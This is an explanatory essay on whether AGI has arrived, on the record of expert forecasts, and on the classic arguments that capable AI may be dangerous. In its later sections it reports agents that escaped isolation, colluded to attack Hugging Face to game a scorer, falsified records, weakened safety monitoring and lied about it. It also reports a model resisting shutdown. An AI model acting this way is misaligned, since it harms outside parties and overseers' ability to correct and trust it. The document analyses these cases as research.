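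The case that AGI has arrived is stronger if the term refers to breadth. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research and advisory firm Forrester accepts Huang's conclusion but calls his claim closer to marketing than measurement. It accuses the sceptics of shifting the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. A person doesn't have to be excellent at everything to be generally intelligent, and it would be odd to demand more of a machine.

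Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus uses a list of ten tasks that he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's complaint is fair for some of these tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, which hardly anyone can do. It is less fair to Marcus's other standard, the definition he co-wrote with Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

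Google DeepMind's researchers use a scale with several levels rather than a single threshold. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, the scale compares AI with people who are skilled at each task, over a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" AGI has to match the median skilled person and "expert" AGI the top tenth. The researchers' 2025 update put AI at "emerging" AGI, the level below competent. That was before Astra, and the best models are now well past the median professional on many tasks in mathematics and software. The low scores for judgement and freelance work suggest that they haven't reached the median across the whole range.

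Chollet's standard gives the most surprising answer, because Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than most people. But ARC Prize had cautioned that solving its test would not prove AGI. AGI Society adds that Astra shouldn't be credited with everything OpenAI's systems can do, since a stronger internal model produced the company's most famous recent proof. Otherwise the claim would describe a collection of systems, each used for different tasks, rather than one general system.

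Disagreement over whether AGI has arrived isn't convincing evidence that it hasn't, because people who define AGI differently could go on disagreeing whatever the machines did. Huxiu treats it as evidence, arguing that nobody would dispute real AGI.

Much of the dispute is about learning. If an AGI has to learn as widely as people do, it would have to get better at a job over months, as a new employee does. Astra can master an unfamiliar game in one sitting, but its network doesn't change as a result. Its defenders can reply that an agent with good notes doesn't need to change, and that employers care about the work, not whether the agent's memory is in its network or its notes. Longer tests could settle whether notes are enough by giving an agent the same job for a year and checking whether it improves as much as a person would.

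## What experts forecast, and how the forecasts have done

Nobody in the mid-2010s could calculate when AGI would arrive, so people who wanted a date asked experts. The best-known poll is in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied.

Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. They also estimated the likelihood of five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The table shows the median years and, in the last column, the average combined probability of the two bad outcomes.

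| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

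The overall date of 2040 is early mainly because 42% of the replies came from people from the AGI conferences, who had chosen to work on AGI. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The conference groups were also more worried than the others.

Sceptics may have declined to take part. Hubert Dreyfus did, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to reply, but only three did.

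### Opinions about methods

The questionnaire also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. People could tick as many of 17 options as they liked, and these are some of the results:

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
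| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever work | 17.8% |

No approach got a majority. The most general systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on very large datasets with fast hardware, but each of those three was chosen by fewer than 40% of respondents. Respondents chose cognitive science most often, but it has contributed much less to these systems. The third of respondents who chose unknown methods were partly right, since the transformer did not appear until 2017.

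None of the most-cited authors ticked emulation, compared with 46% of the people from the AGI conferences. Müller and Bostrom didn't attach much importance to the exact options, which they included partly to make people think before giving a date. They found no relevant link between the methods people favoured and the dates they gave.

### Etzioni's poll and Walsh's

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, doubted that these polls represented the field. In March 2016 he had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ask 193 of its fellows, who are mostly senior researchers, when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

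Etzioni published the results under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he had not asked about threats. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the risk directly, and according to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the most-cited authors they surveyed put the chance of a bad outcome at 15% or more.

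The two polls don't conflict much on dates either. The most-cited authors thought HLMI had only an even chance of arriving by 2050, so most of them would naturally have put superintelligence more than 25 years away.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, tested more carefully whether AGI enthusiasts had made the previous forecasts too early. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and surveyed 200 authors from leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of a news article about a poker program. The median dates for an even chance of HLMI were 2061 for the AI authors, 2065 for the roboticists, and 2039 for the news readers. Müller and Bostrom's overall date of 2040 was closest to that of the news readers, who represented non-expert opinion.

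### How the wording changed the answer

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, and her colleagues ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) replied. Their paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used a stricter definition of HLMI, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

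They put the question in different ways to different people. These are the median answers in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016):

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many years until there is an even chance of HLMI? | 40 years |
| How likely is HLMI within 40 years? | 30% |
| How many years until there is an even chance that machines could do every occupation? | 90 years |
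| How likely is HLMI within 20 years? | 10% |
| How likely is it that machines could do every occupation within 20 years? | 0.01% |

If the answers were consistent, the second would be 50%. The answers about HLMI and occupations are even less consistent. A machine that does every task better than people can also do every occupation, so all occupations can't become automatable later than HLMI arrives. When Grace and colleagues combined the two ways of asking for a date, they got 45 years for HLMI and 122 for the automation of all occupations.

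People who got the occupations question had just estimated when truck driving, surgery and other specific jobs would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last. They were probably picturing something harder than people who had only read a definition did. The effect was still there seven years later, in the 2023 version of the survey, where the gap was 69 years according to a comment on the forum post *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*.

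Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference, which is odd if the forecasts were based on expertise.

The median researcher gave a 10% chance of a bad outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Müller and Bostrom reported averages, which a few very worried people can raise a lot, so their much higher figures are not directly comparable.

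### The record of earlier predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had already given reasons to distrust such dates. They used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and the dates were often 50 years apart. About a third of the experts' predictions (21 of 62) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

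Armstrong and Sotala tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found it wrong. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check gave a date within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

They thought experts would do badly at this task because they get no timely feedback. Someone who predicts AGI in 20 years has to wait that long to learn whether the prediction was right, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day. They also distinguished grind, a known amount of work whose duration people can estimate, from insight, a missing idea whose arrival nobody can predict. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

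Part of the result was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. They had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala acknowledged the error in a 2016 post with the same title.

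When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's field, 54% of those from AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. So there is no good support for the claim that experts predict just like everyone else, although a weaker preference for dates about 20 years away remains.

Another problem with the collection is that it includes only people who chose to publish a date. Polls of ordinary researchers were more cautious, so the field's reputation for wild optimism comes largely from its most outspoken members. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 18% said within 20 years, 19% said 50 years, and the largest group, 25%, said more than 50. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those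 who voted thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Grace's survey also asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, so some of the answers can be checked without waiting for AGI.

Levermore (2023) compared the forecasts with what had happened by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, so he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones and that the experts had expected about nine.

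He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which measures how far probabilities were from what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Levermore gave each milestone a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, usually rounding down. His score works out like this:

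- Winning at poker was at 90% and happened, which adds 0.01.
- Seven milestones were at 50%. Each adds 0.25 whatever happened, or 1.75 in all.
- Eighteen were at 10% and didn't happen. They add 0.01 each, or 0.18.
- Six were at 10% and did happen. They add 0.81 each, or 4.86.

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a score of 0.21. The experts would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to happen 1.5 times as soon (0.29), so their general sense of speed was good.

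The experts were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who correctly guessed that about nine of the 32 would happen, but had no idea which, could have given each a probability of 9/32, or 28%. These forecasts would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts'. Levermore's rounding makes the experts look slightly worse than they were. Even so, only half of the eight milestones they rated most likely had happened, compared with a quarter of the rest.

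The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted 11 milestones, adding the high-school history essay, which AI managed in 2023, the year the experts had expected. He was impressed until he looked at Grace's repeat survey from summer 2022. This time, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. ChatGPT met five of them about three months after the survey closed, when the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They even expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019.

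Alexander suspected that people habitually said "about six years" for anything that sounded fairly hard. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel did well partly because the pace of progress happened to match this habitual guess.

By December 2026 some of the longer forecasts have come due. The table converts the experts' answers into calendar years.

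| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | Good enough in 2019 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2018 | 2020 | No known win |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from the screen image | 2018 | 2021 | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals by 2019, but did not work from the screen image |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2018 | 2021 | Robots fold laundry, apparently not that fast |
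| Write a good high-school history essay | 2018 | 2023 | Met in 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2019 | 2023 | Met by about 2024 |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2019 | 2026 | Met in 2021 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2026 | 2046 | No known case |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2031 | 2051 | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2026 | 2066 | Largely met in 2026 |

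Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. AI has clearly reached at least 13: Levermore's ten, the essay, translation and the Putnam. The true number is probably higher, because nobody has tried some of the tests exactly as the survey worded them, and whether AI has passed others depends on interpretation. For example, Levermore marked "all Atari games" as unmet, although Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set.

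The clearest pattern, which Levermore had already noticed in 2023, is that AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and programming but behind them in games and robotics.

### The mathematics of 2025 and 2026

The forecasts for mathematics were the furthest out. The Putnam is a yearly contest for North American undergraduates, and most entrants solve very little. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The model used far more computation than a contest would allow, but the milestone set no limit on computation. The researchers of 2016 had given AI only a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by 2031.

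The milestone on theorems was more demanding, because AI would have to think of publishable theorems itself and prove them "routinely and autonomously". The experts gave this a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 50 years. When Grace's team asked another group for the 10-year chance, the median answer was 5%.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians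 ran several checkers on the proof and confirmed it the next day.

These results go well beyond what a top journal requires. AI also produces proofs routinely, having solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. It is less clear that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis "autonomously." According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People also posed the famous problems, so solving them doesn't show that AI can choose good theorems for itself. Even so, AI met most of the milestone about 40 years before the even-odds date.

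Much later forecasts were hardly better. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. The following year, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast was not wrong, but it did not suggest that two such problems would be solved within about a year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected this, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

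The respondents to the 2022 survey did worst overall but much better on mathematics. They brought the forecasts forward from 2051 to 2027 for the Putnam and from 2066 to 2037 for the theorems.

Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, but the distinction between grind and insight now looks less sharp. Companies improved their models largely through steady work, whose progress is easy to extrapolate, and the models then produced some of the insights.

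### The newest forecasts

Todd scored forecasts against the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

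His own forecasts also missed. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reported much smaller errors than the ones Todd found, though mostly in the same direction. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of computer use, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The errors may have been smaller because these forecasts looked only a year ahead.

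In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The experts' median date, assuming this happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

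Newspapers usually report only the 2050 date, which leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are rough because the medians come from separate questions. Machine learning researchers in 2016 gave about the same date for HLMI. The definitions differ, but ten years of very fast progress seem to have moved expert opinion less than one might expect.

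The same panel underestimated the pace of progress on a question that could be checked soon. Its experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

### From milestones to a date for AGI

The record supports expecting AGI earlier than the experts say, but by much less than the decades that the mathematics alone would suggest.

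Under the stricter definitions, AGI arrives only when machines can do even the hardest tasks. The date of HLMI in Grace's sense therefore depends on the tasks AI is slowest to learn, such as physical work, and the experts of 2016 were too optimistic about those. Research mathematics also turned out to need less general ability than people had assumed. In 2026, machines proved great theorems while still unable to do many other tasks.

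Respondents can't have derived their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from their dates for particular tasks. In 2016 the median answer was 40 years for HLMI, which includes every task, and 50 years for proving theorems, which is only one of them. Since the HLMI estimate didn't account for theorems, better information about them can't directly correct it.

Success on short-term questions is also weak evidence of long-term accuracy. Levermore found nothing to show whether people who forecast well over five years also do so over forty. The recent failures are less independent than they look, and so are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because mathematics, programming and time horizons all improved for much the same reasons.

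The record justifies more uncertainty in both directions, and earlier forecast dates for work that a computer can check. It gives less reason to change the dates for everything else. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

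## Why a capable machine might not be beneficial

A machine could pass every test of general intelligence and still do great harm. The best-known argument for this is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which drew on work by the statistician I. J. Good, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell made a similar case in the same year. The argument has four premises:

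1. Intelligence can serve almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.
3. The goals people write down leave out much of what they care about.
4. Machines might improve faster than people can correct them.

If all four are true, a superintelligent machine could take control away from people while pursuing a goal nobody would endorse. Bostrom thought this could lead to human extinction, though the typical researcher in Grace's 2016 survey thought an outcome that bad was unlikely.

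In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it ends up turning the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. The example is simple enough to test each premise against, though it isn't a prediction.

### Goals and intelligence

Bostrom called the first premise the orthogonality thesis. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) compares it to David Hume's view that reason serves our passions and can't produce them. The paperclip machine uses its intelligence to work out which plan leads to the most paperclips. If it becomes more intelligent, it will find better plans, but finding them won't show it that paperclips aren't worth making.

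A machine that can rewrite its own program could in principle give itself a better goal, but Soares argued in his essay for MIRI that it would judge this change as it judges any other plan, by the results it predicts. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would make fewer of them if it started to care about art, so it has a reason to leave its goal alone.

Ben Goertzel doubted that goals and intelligence are so separable. Reviewing the book in 2015, he objected that Bostrom had shown at most that such a mind was possible, not that anyone was likely to build one. He thought that a mind's goals develop along with its understanding, so a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would probably have outgrown the goal of making paperclips. He was right that the orthogonality thesis doesn't predict which goals developers are likely to produce. But a machine's goals could change as it learns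 without becoming good for people.

Deutsch rejected this view because he thought an AGI would be a person, able to question its goals as well as pursue them. In the full version of his 2012 essay, he wrote that exceptionally creative people have always been able to do enormous harm, and that this has nothing to do with AGIs. In a later talk, according to Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he said that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking would be slavery. If AGIs would be people, this is a serious moral objection to some ways of controlling them, but it doesn't make them safe. A person who could think a thousand times faster than everyone else and copy himself would be much more dangerous than any tyrant so far.

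### Staying switched on and gathering resources

If someone switches the machine off, the factory will make no more paperclips, so the machine has a reason to prevent the shutdown even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. It also has a reason to acquire more steel, money and computing power, because it can use them to make more paperclips. Omohundro made this argument in 2008. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014) quotes his later example of a chess program whose goal would give it reasons for "breaking into computers and robbing banks".

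There are exceptions. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might change its own goals so that it always keeps its promises, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it. Trade might also restrain a machine, since at first it would find buying steel easier than taking it by force. Soares accepted this, but argued that a machine has a reason to trade only while trading brings it more than taking what it needs. He said the most uncertain of his claims was that a machine could become strong enough to take what it needs.

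Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, said at a debate in December 2015 that machines wouldn't have the drives that make people harm each other. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) reports that he could think of no reason to build self-preservation into a machine. The reply is that nobody has to build it in, because the machine can work out that staying on helps it reach its goal. This applies only to a system that plans ahead in the real world. An ordinary chess program doesn't resist when someone closes it, because it considers only moves on the board.

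Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, therefore suggested in 2012 that developers build tools instead of agents. A tool version of the factory machine would list several ways to make more paperclips, with their likely results, and leave the decision to a human manager. Everitt and colleagues give the usual reply that the incentives to build agents anyway would be too strong. A machine that carries out its own plans saves the manager work, and a company that refuses to use such machines may lose to competitors that use them. Both sides were partly right, since chatbots that only answered questions came first, but companies began turning them into agents as soon as they could.

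Müller thought a superintelligence might have no goals at all. He also thought that, with so little known about it, research on its risks was in danger of resembling "theological speculation".

If such a machine does have goals, it is hard to test. Bostrom pointed out that while the paperclip machine is weak, its best plan is to run the factory well and do as its owners ask. It would gain by disobeying only once they could no longer stop it. He called this switch the treacherous turn. Good behaviour by a weak machine is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. This also makes the theory hard to disprove, since a safe machine would behave well too.

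### What the instructions leave out

Russell's main point was that a machine may sacrifice things that matter if its goal doesn't mention them. Suppose the paperclip factory has 100 units of electricity, and each unit can either make 10 paperclips or help run a filter that keeps waste out of the river. The owner would be happy with 80 units for production and 20 for the filter, which gives 800 paperclips and a clean river. But the stated goal counts only paperclips, so the machine will turn the filter off completely to raise production to 1,000, however little the last few paperclips are worth to anyone.

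The owner can add the river to the goal, but the machine will then skimp on something else the goal leaves out, such as the workers' safety. Russell argued that a powerful optimiser will often give extreme values to the variables missing from its goal if doing so brings even a small gain.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought this made no sense for a truly intelligent machine. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) discusses a machine whose goal is to make people happy and which decides to put everyone on a pleasure-producing drug. The machine would know that its designers did not mean this, because they would be telling it so. Loosemore argued that a machine that ignored such obvious evidence of a mistake would make similar mistakes everywhere else, and so would be too incompetent to be dangerous.

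The standard reply, as GiveWell explained it, is that the danger comes from a machine intensely pursuing the exact goal it has, not from one failing to understand what people wanted. The paperclip machine could know that its owner likes clean rivers, but this knowledge would affect its behaviour only if its goal depended on what the owner wants.

Loosemore could answer that a sensible designer would make the goal depend on that. This is a good answer, but it is a proposal for building the machine correctly and no longer shows that every clever machine would be safe.

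### How fast machines could improve

Good argued in 1965 that people might not have time to find and correct mistakes in a machine's goal. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion, and wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

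Bostrom expressed the speed of this process as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort applied}}{\text{difficulty of improving further}}$$

Suppose that machines do all the research on their own design, that they first take 12 months to double their ability, and that each doubling lets them work twice as fast. What happens next depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before:

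| Each doubling is | Months taken by the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no harder | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | All further doublings would fit within 24 months |
| 1.5 times as hard | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | All further doublings would fit within 48 months |
| twice as hard | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady progress, no explosion |
| three times as hard | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows down |

Physical limits would eventually stop improvement in the first two cases, but perhaps only far above human ability. Whether an intelligence explosion would happen therefore depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and in 2014 nobody had useful measurements of this for AI.

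Toby Walsh, whose survey of AI and robotics experts gave later dates than Bostrom's, was sceptical. Among other objections summarised by Everitt and colleagues, he argued that speed isn't enough, because a dog that thought faster would still lose to a decent human chess player. He also saw no reason why improvement should take off at the human level, and thought that returns might diminish. Bostrom replied to the point about speed that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of thinking in a day. That speed is a good reason to expect trouble controlling a machine that is already as intelligent as a person, but it doesn't answer the objection about diminishing returns.

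Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, thought the worry was premature. At the 2015 debate, he compared it to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to the star system Alpha Centauri. Shane Legg replied that it was better to prepare in advance than to look for answers once people needed them. Ng's objection assumed there was plenty of time, and it looks much weaker now than it did then.

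### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 then took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

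Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make.

This is strong evidence that an ordinary goal can lead a machine to harmful side goals. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, and all they stood to gain was a score. Some also joined to obtain passwords or shared computing resources, which is close to what Omohundro predicted. But self-preservation mattered less than his argument might suggest. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information for the others.

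The agents' attempts to tamper with their scores led them to attack outsiders. GiveWell had raised the possibility in 2015 that a machine with a bad goal might just tamper with its own reward and leave people alone.

Findings by Wijk and colleagues count strongly against Loosemore's argument that understanding what people want would restrain a machine. Agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. However, one agent reasoned that the attack was malicious and refused to take part. Such understanding can evidently restrain a machine, but it can't be relied on to do so.

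Evidence for the treacherous turn is weaker. Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the records, always on a small scale, but they did so to fool the scorer. In his summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report, and they covered only one week of a longer series of events. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, including a model that had taken part in the attack. Readers commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong complained about this. They also quoted the investigators'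 estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs made the task impossible. This probably made cheating much more common than it would be in normal use, though people also accidentally give machines impossible tasks in ordinary work.

METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. On 20 October, according to ABC News, the company described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said harmless over-persistence might explain this, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

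The clearest evidence on whether a machine would try to stay switched on comes from a 2025 experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research. The researchers gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials, and still did so in 7 when explicitly told to allow it. The remaining resistance would be a problem for someone trying to switch the model off, whether it came from reasoning like the paperclip machine's or from training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks whatever got in the way.

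### How much of AI research is done by AI

An intelligence explosion requires AI to do AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely by itself.

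Anthropic's staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from the company's internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. The ratings are a weak point because they depend on a model's judgement of its own contribution. The rise since February is too large to come from grading alone, but the exact percentage could easily be wrong.

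A machine can do more of the work without speeding it up to the same degree. Engineers at Anthropic contributed about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated, from 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. But according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative,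 so outsiders can't check the main reasons for the conclusion.

If the factor of two is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, and her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Models improve because of better methods and because of more computing power. Suppose that better methods normally provide 60% of the progress, the lower of two figures suggested in *My picture of the present in AI*. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2).
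2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each. To go 2.7 times as fast with the same computing power, researchers need to get about seven times as much done (2.7² ≈ 7).
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the total is about ten times.

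Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its assessment, says that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year.

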